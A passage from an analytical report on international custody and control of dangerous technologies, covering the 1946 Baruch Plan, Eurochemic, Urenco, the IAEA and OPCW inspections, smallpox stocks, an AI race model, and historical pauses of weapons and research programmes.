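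The board left the timing of the American handover to negotiators. Acheson's committee expected the United States to share basic science early, industrial methods later and the design of the bomb last. The authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants and finally work on explosives. The United States could continue making bombs until an unspecified stage. The board maintained that the order of these steps would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it would work. This was true of the finished system, but in the early stages other countries would have to open their mines to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs.

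### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a committee of governments separate from the similarly named American agency that Congress created later that year. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. On 14 June 1946 he presented a tougher version and told the delegates that they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

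Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He wanted no country to be able to veto it, although the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members of the Security Council could ordinarily each block the Council from acting. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left mining and refining to private industry, subject to licences or inspection. This undermined the board's reasoning, because if companies could legally mine uranium, a mine would no longer be a warning sign in itself, and inspectors would again have to find out where the ore went.

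Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite order of events.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The authority | The authority, except for mines and refineries | National governments |
| First step | The authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
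| When the United States gives up its bombs | Not specified | After controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Response to a violation | Other countries act, alone or together | Punishment that no country can veto | Punishment under each country's own law, with the veto kept |

Each government was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union disclose both while the United States kept its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have made the United States destroy its bombs with no authority able to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

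Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought irrelevant. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they chose, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. They were probably right, but Baruch had told Americans that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to give way.

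On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union cast a formal veto in the Security Council in June 1948. That November the General Assembly endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6 but had no power to carry it out. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

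### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that removing any one of them would probably not have saved it. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

Distrust is the most familiar explanation for the plan's failure. The American and Soviet governments were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe, Germany and Iran, and in February 1946 Americans learned of Soviet atomic spies. But Soviet leaders also had good reason to fear even an honest survey, a problem that goodwill might not have solved. Any survey thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to drop their bombs. American planners in the late 1940s had great trouble choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, and several American generals favoured attacking before it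 had an atomic bomb.

A better-designed plan might have eased Soviet objections a little. The United States could have matched each Soviet disclosure with a concession of its own, such as a halt to bomb production, and dropped the argument over the veto. But even the board's original version would have sent foreign geologists and engineers across the Soviet Union, and Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind.

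There is good evidence that both sides were insincere, although the members of Lilienthal's board seem to have meant what they wrote. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly to ensure that the Soviet Union took the blame. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda and any information it could get about the American programme. Baruch preferred no agreement to a compromise because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Groves usually told officials that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one less than three years after the commission's vote, so the Americans had badly overestimated the advantage they would keep if the talks failed.

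The hardest explanation to dismiss seems to be that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He committed himself fully in August 1945, after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is one diplomat's memory, but it fits what the Soviet government did. The American proposals still mattered, because Stalin was responding to an American monopoly that nobody ever offered to end early. He would probably have refused such an offer.

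In Hatz's review, one group of researchers argues that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military strength would have made a fair bargain easier to find. But by the time the two countries were equal, each had a large arsenal to lose, and neither seriously offered to hand it to an international owner.

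### An authority without a record

Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The failure of the 1946 negotiations supports this claim for rivals when one of them already has the weapon. In some ways 1946 was an unusually good time to try, because a world war had just ended and everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities. But the failure is weaker evidence about what allies could agree on, or what rivals could agree on before any of them had a bomb.

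The 1946 plan provides no evidence of how well the proposed authority would have looked after its plants, because the authority was never created. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the authority as a precedent for an international AI body, but it is a precedent only for the design of such a body. Researchers can at most compare that design with what happened to other custodians.

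The board was right that inspectors need to understand the machinery as well as the operators do. Japan's regulator had to rely on TEPCO's calculations, and the US Department of Energy relied on its contractors to find safety problems. An authority that ran its own reactors would have avoided that dependence. Its staff would also not have been competing with a rival nation, although they might still have faced tight budgets and demands for cheap power.

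But the board wanted one authority to both develop and control atomic energy, and regarded this as one of the plan's main strengths. The authority would have had the same conflict of interest as the American Atomic Energy Commission. It would also have taught dangerous skills to staff from many countries, any of whom could have taken those skills home, as Khan later did from the Netherlands.

The board classed activities as safe or dangerous only by how readily they could contribute to making bombs. A power reactor that could contaminate a whole region in an accident counted as safe if its fuel was hard to turn into a weapon. The board suggested that the Security Council or another United Nations body might oversee the authority, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. Such a body could have asked for reports and questioned the budget, but it would have needed its own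 engineers to judge whether a reactor was fit to run and the power to shut down one that was not.

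## What international bodies have owned and run since

Governments never set up the authority that Lilienthal's board designed, but from 1957 they gave international bodies some smaller parts of its intended work, including running a plutonium plant and later holding a reserve of reactor fuel. For most of the rest they relied on inspection, which the board had thought inadequate.

### A plutonium plant with thirteen member countries

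Eurochemic came closest to the board's authority. Thirteen European countries formed it under a convention of December 1957 to reprocess used reactor fuel, which means dissolving it and separating out the plutonium and remaining uranium. The company's shareholders were governments, public institutions and private firms, and it owned and ran a plant near Mol in Belgium.

Eurochemic's members wanted to learn the dangerous skills that the 1946 board had wanted to keep inside one organisation. In 2005, the IAEA's expert group on shared nuclear plants called Eurochemic a success as a training centre but a poor model for stopping the spread of weapons, because members were free to build plants of their own.

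According to Belgoprocess' *Eurochemic*, a brochure from the company that later dismantled the plant, the construction budget rose from $21.4 million to $35.75 million. The plant opened in 1966 with 378 staff of thirteen nationalities. By 1974 it had separated 677 kilograms of plutonium and recovered 1,363 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's planning figure is 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb, so the plutonium alone would have been enough for more than 80 bombs.

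Belgium was responsible for safety at the site. A separate treaty set up a system of control to ensure that joint plants of this kind did not "further any military purpose" (text held by the British foreign ministry, FCDO 1960).

Eurochemic could process at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year, too little to compete with the national plants that its largest members wanted. Its *Activity Report 1981* (1982) still lists French and German shareholders and records only the Dutch and Turkish governments as having withdrawn. Belgoprocess nevertheless writes that France and Germany soon quit the partnership, and in 1971 French and German reprocessors did join British ones in a cartel to divide the European market. Eurochemic stopped reprocessing at the end of 1974 for economic reasons. The IAEA's experts also blamed its need to get money and decisions from many governments.

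The members worked together on the waste for another ten years, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996). By the end of 1981, Eurochemic had mixed 1,414 cubic metres of it with bitumen and put 7,908 drums into storage. That December, the contents of four drums caught fire while workers were filling them. By the company's own account, the consequences were limited.

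Belgium had agreed in 1978 to take over the site, and its government considered restarting the plant before deciding in 1985 to close it for good. The thirteen countries agreed a budget to help pay for dismantling, but the Belgian state has committed to paying for the whole clean-up. *Spending review*, from the Belgian budget ministry (SPF BOSA), puts spending at €1.48 billion by the end of 2021, with another €5.21 billion to come. These figures also cover a neighbouring waste site, so Eurochemic's own share is unclear. Still, the plant cost only about $300 million to build in 2021 prices, and Belgium paid about a seventh of that.

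A private reprocessing plant from the same years left taxpayers with a similar bill. Nuclear Fuel Services, an American company, ran a plant at West Valley, New York, from 1966 to 1972. It then gave up the business and left the waste to the state and federal governments, which are still cleaning it up. International ownership therefore does not explain why Eurochemic's waste was expensive. The host country paid because the site would remain on its territory whatever the other shareholders did.

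### What Euratom's ownership of fuel allows

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is on paper the largest international owner of dangerous material. Six countries founded it in 1957, and its treaty makes plutonium and enriched uranium in members' civil industries the property of the Community. Material for defence is exempt, so France's weapons do not belong to Euratom.

During the Euratom negotiations, France argued for a monopoly over supply and ownership. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, the French delegation thought this would guarantee every member access to fuel, allow effective checks on its use and give Europe influence in nuclear matters comparable to the superpowers'. The treaty gave France much of what it asked for. Article 52 gives a supply agency first claim on nuclear material produced in member states and the exclusive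 right to conclude supply contracts (EUR-Lex, 2016).

But Euratom has little of what people usually mean by ownership. The same treaty gives whoever properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and the agency's rights. A power company therefore chooses its fuel, burns it and bears the cost. It usually also negotiates its own contract, which the agency then signs.

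Euratom's legal ownership of civil plutonium in Britain involved little in practice. It lapsed when Britain's transition out of Euratom ended in December 2020, but the plutonium, including the world's largest stock, at Sellafield, stayed where it was under the same operator.

Euratom's inspectors matter more than its legal ownership of fissile material. In 1990, after a fuel factory at Lingen in Germany had shipped uranium to the United States by mistake, the European Commission put the factory under outside administration for four months. The European Court upheld the decision. The penalty came from the Euratom treaty's chapter on safeguards, and the Commission could have imposed it even if the factory had owned the uranium outright.

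### Sharing a company: Urenco and Eurodif

Urenco, the enrichment company whose designs Khan stole, has lasted much longer than Eurochemic. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to share centrifuge technology in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, mainly because enriching uranium separately for their own reactors would have cost each country too much. According to Urenco, the British and Dutch governments now each hold a third of the shares, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE hold the rest.

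The three governments deal with security through a Joint Committee, which decides who may buy enriched uranium, which information stays secret, where major plants go and whether outsiders may receive the technology. Urenco's managers decide whether a project makes commercial sense. The IAEA's experts thought this division of responsibilities worked well and found that it had never disrupted operations.

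The partners took more than twenty years to become one company. They had planned to use a single centrifuge design, but each had spent heavily on its own and would not give it up. They first agreed to own equal shares in every plant, then changed the formula to two-thirds national ownership and later to 90 per cent, before merging the business in 1993. By 2005 plant design was in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A partner could leave on a year's notice, but would have found it hard to make new centrifuges alone.

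Enrichment plants measure their output in separative work units. The Dutch plant can supply about 5.1 million a year, and Urenco plans to raise this to about 6.6 million by 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). Producing enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, so the plant's current annual capacity would be enough for about a thousand bombs, although it makes only reactor fuel.

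The Joint Committee has less power over its own members. Britain has asked Urenco to support a military enrichment programme, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) finds that the other partners have no legal power under the treaties to stop Britain from building a dedicated plant. The ban on military use applies only to partners without nuclear weapons, and the committee has no explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member. The Dutch government could still object as a shareholder or apply political pressure.

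Eurodif enriched uranium in France without sharing the technology with its foreign investors. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran invested in one plant and were each entitled to part of its output. France kept the secret parts of the process to itself and managed the plant, which French authorities regulated. This protected the design better than Urenco's system did, but the foreign partners had to trust France's confidential assessment of any new technology.

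They also had to pay for uranium they might not need. Italy took a 23 per cent share and then built fewer reactors than it expected. Iran had the same problem and eventually got most of its investment back. The French share of the plant grew as a result. The plant closed in 2012.

### A uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

Countries without enrichment plants worry that suppliers may cut them off for political reasons, which gives them a respectable argument for building their own. An international fuel reserve would weaken that argument. Governments studied joint fuel centres and stores from the 1950s to the 1980s. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds that the proposals were never carried out, mainly because states could not agree on terms. Prices also counted against them. A 1977 IAEA study found that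 regional reprocessing would pay with uranium at $40 a pound but not at $30, and by 1980 the price had fallen below $30.

The IAEA eventually created a much smaller scheme, a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to start up one large reactor. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments would contribute too. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, Kazakhstan agreed to host it in 2015, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The IAEA owns the uranium, and the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, part of Kazakhstan's state-controlled uranium company, stores and guards it under Kazakh safety regulation.

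A country can buy from the reserve only if its normal supply has failed for political rather than commercial reasons, it has a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and it pays the market price in advance. The IAEA's experts had worried that a buyer would need the approval of a board of 35 governments instead of dealing with one supplier. To avoid this, the board set the conditions beforehand and let the Director General apply them. The arrangement has yet to face a real test, such as a request from a country that a powerful board member wants to punish.

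Ho and colleagues list the reserve among organisations that hold dangerous technologies, as a precedent for an international AI body. The precedent is weak because uranium at this level of enrichment cannot be used in a bomb, and the IAEA relies on someone else to look after it.

### The last smallpox virus

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, that kept the smallpox virus, became the last person to die of the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already asking laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and her death made the request more urgent. By 1984 only two acknowledged collections remained, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its collection in 1994 to Vector, a state laboratory near Novosibirsk.

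The WHO inspects both laboratories about every two years but does not run them. An expert committee reviews each proposal for research on the live virus. These controls depend on the two governments' consent, because the WHO cannot fine a laboratory or take the virus away.

In 1996 the WHO's member states agreed that the two collections of smallpox virus should be destroyed by June 1999. They then postponed this until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 postponed it again without setting a new date. They debated the question in 2007, 2011 and 2014 but still set no date. Supporters of keeping the virus say that scientists need it to test drugs and vaccines. Opponents reply that an escape could restart the disease and that much of the research is finished, since American regulators approved a smallpox drug in 2018 and a safer vaccine in 2019. Destroying the collections would also achieve less than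 it once would have, because someone could probably rebuild the virus. Canadian researchers reported in 2018 that they had built horsepox, a close relative, from purchased pieces of DNA.

Inspecting the two laboratories cannot show whether either government holds smallpox elsewhere. Kanatjan Alibekov, who described the missing filter at Sverdlovsk, also said that the Soviet Union had made tonnes of smallpox as a weapon while serving as one of the WHO's two custodians. In 2014 workers clearing an old storeroom at an American government research campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The system has still probably reduced the chance of an accident, because two well-guarded laboratories are easier to watch than dozens of ordinary ones.

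### What nuclear inspectors may demand

The IAEA mainly checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras. At centrifuge plants, they can enter the machine halls at short notice to look for uranium enriched beyond the declared level. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets them visit places where a country has declared no nuclear material, but each country chooses whether to accept it.

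If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the IAEA's board, which can refer the country to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose a penalty itself (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

IAEA inspectors detected a false declaration by North Korea but did not stop it from building nuclear weapons, as inspections were meant to do. In 1992 North Korea said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. It later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

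The inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme during the 1980s. They visited the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, but they had no right to enter other buildings on the same site, where Iraqi scientists were working towards a bomb. They discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider access. Governments wrote the Additional Protocol in response.

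Iran combines both problems. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret plants in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and very thorough inspection in return for sanctions relief. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

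On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation and the inspectors left. They had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some undamaged plants, but not to the bombed enrichment sites, and the IAEA told its board it could no longer say where the uranium was.

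### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more power in principle. It began work in 1997 and has 193 member states. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because one that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation.

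The OPCW's inspectors did their best-known work in Syria, which joined the organisation in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. All of it had left the country for destruction by mid-2014. In April 2017 an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people. The OPCW's team could not safely go there, but it tested samples from victims and found that the victims had been exposed to sarin or a very similar substance.

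That finding also pointed to an earlier failure, because Syria had kept or remade a weapon it was supposed to have given up. The inspectors had overseen the removal of everything Syria declared, but they could not confirm that the declaration was complete. They noticed gaps in it from 2014 and spent a decade asking about them. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let the OPCW look for undeclared sites. The OPCW thought there might be more than a hundred.

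The inspectors in Iraq and Syria checked government declarations competently but were weak at finding anything the governments had hidden. A custodian that ran every legal plant would have the same difficulty finding a secret one. Uranium enrichment and industrial chemistry are legal almost everywhere, so neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can follow the 1946 board's proposal to treat every national plant as a violation.

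### Are international bodies slow, leaky and easy to block?

There is some evidence that international bodies decide too slowly. The uranium reserve received its uranium nine years after it was approved, and the debate over smallpox has lasted thirty years. Having many governments involved made Eurochemic less competitive. But the long wait at its idle plant was mostly due to Belgium, and more than 190 staff maintained the installations while the Belgian government reached a decision. Urenco keeps governments out of commercial decisions, which is a reasonable solution. None of these delays is known to have caused an accident, but these cases offer no evidence about whether an international body could respond within hours, as an AI developer or a reactor operator might need in an emergency.

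Security is a more serious worry. Khan's theft did more harm than anything else in Urenco's history, and Eurochemic deliberately taught reprocessing to staff from thirteen countries. The IAEA's experts pointed out that foreign staff can also make a plant safer, because a host that wanted to divert material would have to do it in front of them. Foreign staff therefore make it harder to take material secretly but easier to take knowledge home. This may be a good trade for plutonium, but it would be a bad one if the danger came from a design or a computer file. Eurodif's approach would then be better, with partners sharing the product while one country kept the technology secret.

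Governments have sometimes written rules to stop national vetoes from blocking action. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following year the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation that job. Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, if a member of the deal complained of a serious breach, the old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. Russia could not veto the sanctions, which returned in late September.

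Such rules work only where countries can act without the objector's cooperation. An objector that physically holds the site or material can block a decision whatever the treaty says. Countries cannot get an inspector into a bombed plant in Iran by voting for it, and the WHO's members cannot destroy virus stored in an American or Russian freezer.

### How rarely they have run the plant

| Case | Owner | Operator | Safety regulator | Outcome |
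|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurochemic | A joint company of thirteen countries | The same company | Belgium | Stopped in 1974; Belgium took over the site |
| Civil nuclear fuel in Europe | Euratom | Power and fuel companies | National regulators | Continues |
| Urenco | Two governments and two utilities | Its own subsidiaries | National regulators | Continues |
| Eurodif | France and foreign partners | A French company | France | Closed in 2012 |
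| Uranium reserve | IAEA | A Kazakh state-controlled company | Kazakhstan | Continues |
| Smallpox stocks | United States and Russia | One state laboratory in each | National authorities | Destruction postponed with no date |

Eurochemic seems to be the only intergovernmental body that has owned and operated an industrial plant for separating weapon-usable material. Urenco does comparable work, but it is a commercial company, and its treaty leaves national authorities in charge of safety.

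Most other examples are research machines. The Soviet Union and its allies founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna in 1956, and it runs a small plutonium-fuelled reactor. Euratom owns a research reactor at Petten in the Netherlands, but a Dutch organisation operates it. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna handles tiny samples of plutonium, and a vial burst there in 2008 without hurting anyone.

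An international body usually holds title, writes the rules or inspects, while a company or national agency does the dangerous work. Governments have mostly chosen this arrangement to keep the technology, the jobs or the option of a weapon. Their reason was not a bad safety record among international operators, which have hardly any record to judge. Eurochemic reprocessed fuel for about eight years without a known major accident, but that is too short a time to show it was safe.

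## Races and the ability to stop

Eurochemic stopped reprocessing because the work did not pay. Stopping is much harder when the work is going well and a rival might finish first.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model fits any technology that heavily rewards the first to finish.

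Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by neglecting safety.

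Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The two effects balance when

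s·e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(e·n)

If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader sets its safety level at 0.1, because at any higher level the runner-up could win by choosing a lower one.

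Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = ½ | 5 teams, e = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 4 and e = ½, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

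Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams are safest when they know nothing. They add that secrecy can hinder trust, and so any agreement to leave the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. The finding is therefore a poor argument for keeping AI research secret.

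### Who the teams are

The model treats companies and governments alike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps its structure, with firms as the players. In the model, the kind of custodian can matter only by changing the number of teams, their enmity, or how much they gain by taking risks.

Changes in the number of teams and in the enmity between them can offset each other. Suppose that two hostile state programmes with enmity of 1 replaced five companies with enmity of ½. If everyone's capability is known, the chance of disaster stays at about 67 per cent, because the extra enmity cancels the benefit of having fewer teams. The model cannot show whether states are more hostile to each other than companies are.

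It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, so no team can shift the harm onto outsiders. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race that is even less like the high-hazard case, because the danger falls only on the team that ignores safety. Both models probably understate the temptation to cut corners when most of the victims are outsiders.

Teams in the model also cannot withdraw. If one could, and the others noticed and adjusted, whether it would benefit from leaving would depend on enmity (e). Suppose there are five teams, none of which knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ = 1. At e = 1, a team that stays has an expected payoff of 0.04, while one that leaves gets nothing because a rival's success is worthless to it. At e = ½, staying is worth 0.24 and leaving is worth 0.25, because the four remaining teams take more care. This tiny advantage disappears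 if the others do not notice the withdrawal.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to the view that each country should race whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes a rival more likely to race too, and that the prize may be smaller than it looks. How rivals respond depends partly on psychology. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players took their opponent's earlier choices into account, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A ministry or a board of directors may behave differently from people playing a game.

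### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found German papers showing that Germany was far from building one. In the model, a leader with no close rival can be completely safe without losing the race, but the project did not slow down. It tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States used two against Japan in August.

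The loss of the rival removed one motive for the project, but the war in the Pacific and the money already spent gave its leaders other reasons to finish. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that the bomb might be used on Japan. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the American war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate mercilessly if the project failed.

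Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left the project. He recalled in *Rotblat Account*, extracts from an essay he wrote forty years later, that Groves had said at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds at that point.

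When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was that they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives, or feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. Security officers presented a file accusing him of spying. He discredited it by checking the dates, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his departure could not start an argument at Los Alamos.

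In July 1945 about 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been given detailed surrender terms and refused them. He probably never saw the petition. The scientists who had a reason to stop had no authority to halt the work, and the officials in charge did not want to.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The American biological weapons programme also belonged to the state, and a president ended it. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), dated 25 November, records that the United States would renounce all biological warfare, whether the agents killed people or only made them ill. The military could continue defensive research, including any offensive research needed to determine what it had to defend against. The defence secretary was to recommend how to dispose of existing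 stocks.

Nixon gave no reasons in the memorandum, but he said publicly that day that biological weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, perhaps including global epidemics. Government reviewers had also doubted the weapons' military value that year, because such weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, argued that it was not in the interest of a rich nuclear power to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing.

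The government was also under political pressure. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army chemical testing ground in Utah in 1968, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up a weapon with few uses was an easy way to respond. The same memorandum kept the chemical arsenal, which officials still thought useful for deterrence and retaliation.

Nixon renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty, and his decision depended little on trust in the Soviet Union. He could accept a Soviet biological weapon because the United States did not need one of its own to deter it. In the memorandum setting out the decision, he ordered the CIA to keep watching other countries' biological programmes.

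President Nixon could order the whole US biological weapons programme to stop, but someone still had to check that every agency complied. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, but Senate investigators learned in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, even though Nixon had extended the ban to toxins in 1970.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a much larger weapons programme than it had before. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Kanatjan Alibekov, its former deputy head, put its staff at more than 30,000. Scientists had told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, so the work looked increasingly valuable just as the government promised to give it up.

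The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a vaccine factory looks much like a weapons plant, so the Soviet Union risked little by cheating. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Alibekov said he believed this until he toured the abandoned American plants in late 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that American intelligence reinforced this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American weapons programme. If so, it undermined the confidence that other parts of the American government needed to build.

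In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992, but outsiders have never inspected Russia's main military laboratories. A single decision-maker can stop a whole programme at once, but that does not make stopping likely. The Soviet leadership had as much authority over its programme as Nixon had over the American one, which he ended, but used that authority to expand it.

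### Pauses by scientists and their funders

In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a harmless bacterium might acquire resistance to antibiotics. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk. In 1976 the American government turned their agreement into rules for the researchers it funded.

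As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and a delay of months did them little harm because their competitors were waiting too. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. The pause might have been harder to arrange a few years later, when investors had money at stake.

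In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers then voluntarily paused such work for a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The funding pause affected 21 projects, ten of which officials later exempted. A review procedure replaced the pause in December 2017.

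In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. The order cut off funding for this work in China, Iran and countries with weak oversight, and suspended it in the United States until the government had a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, but the government missed that deadline.

Supporters of these pauses think that an escaped virus could cause a pandemic, and that no likely discovery would justify that risk. Many virologists reply that the research is defined so vaguely that the pauses also stop work on vaccines and surveillance. A funder can stop only the research it pays for, so a privately funded laboratory could continue in 2014. The 2025 order asked officials to propose ways to extend controls to privately funded research.

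### Solar geoengineering, with no settled custodian

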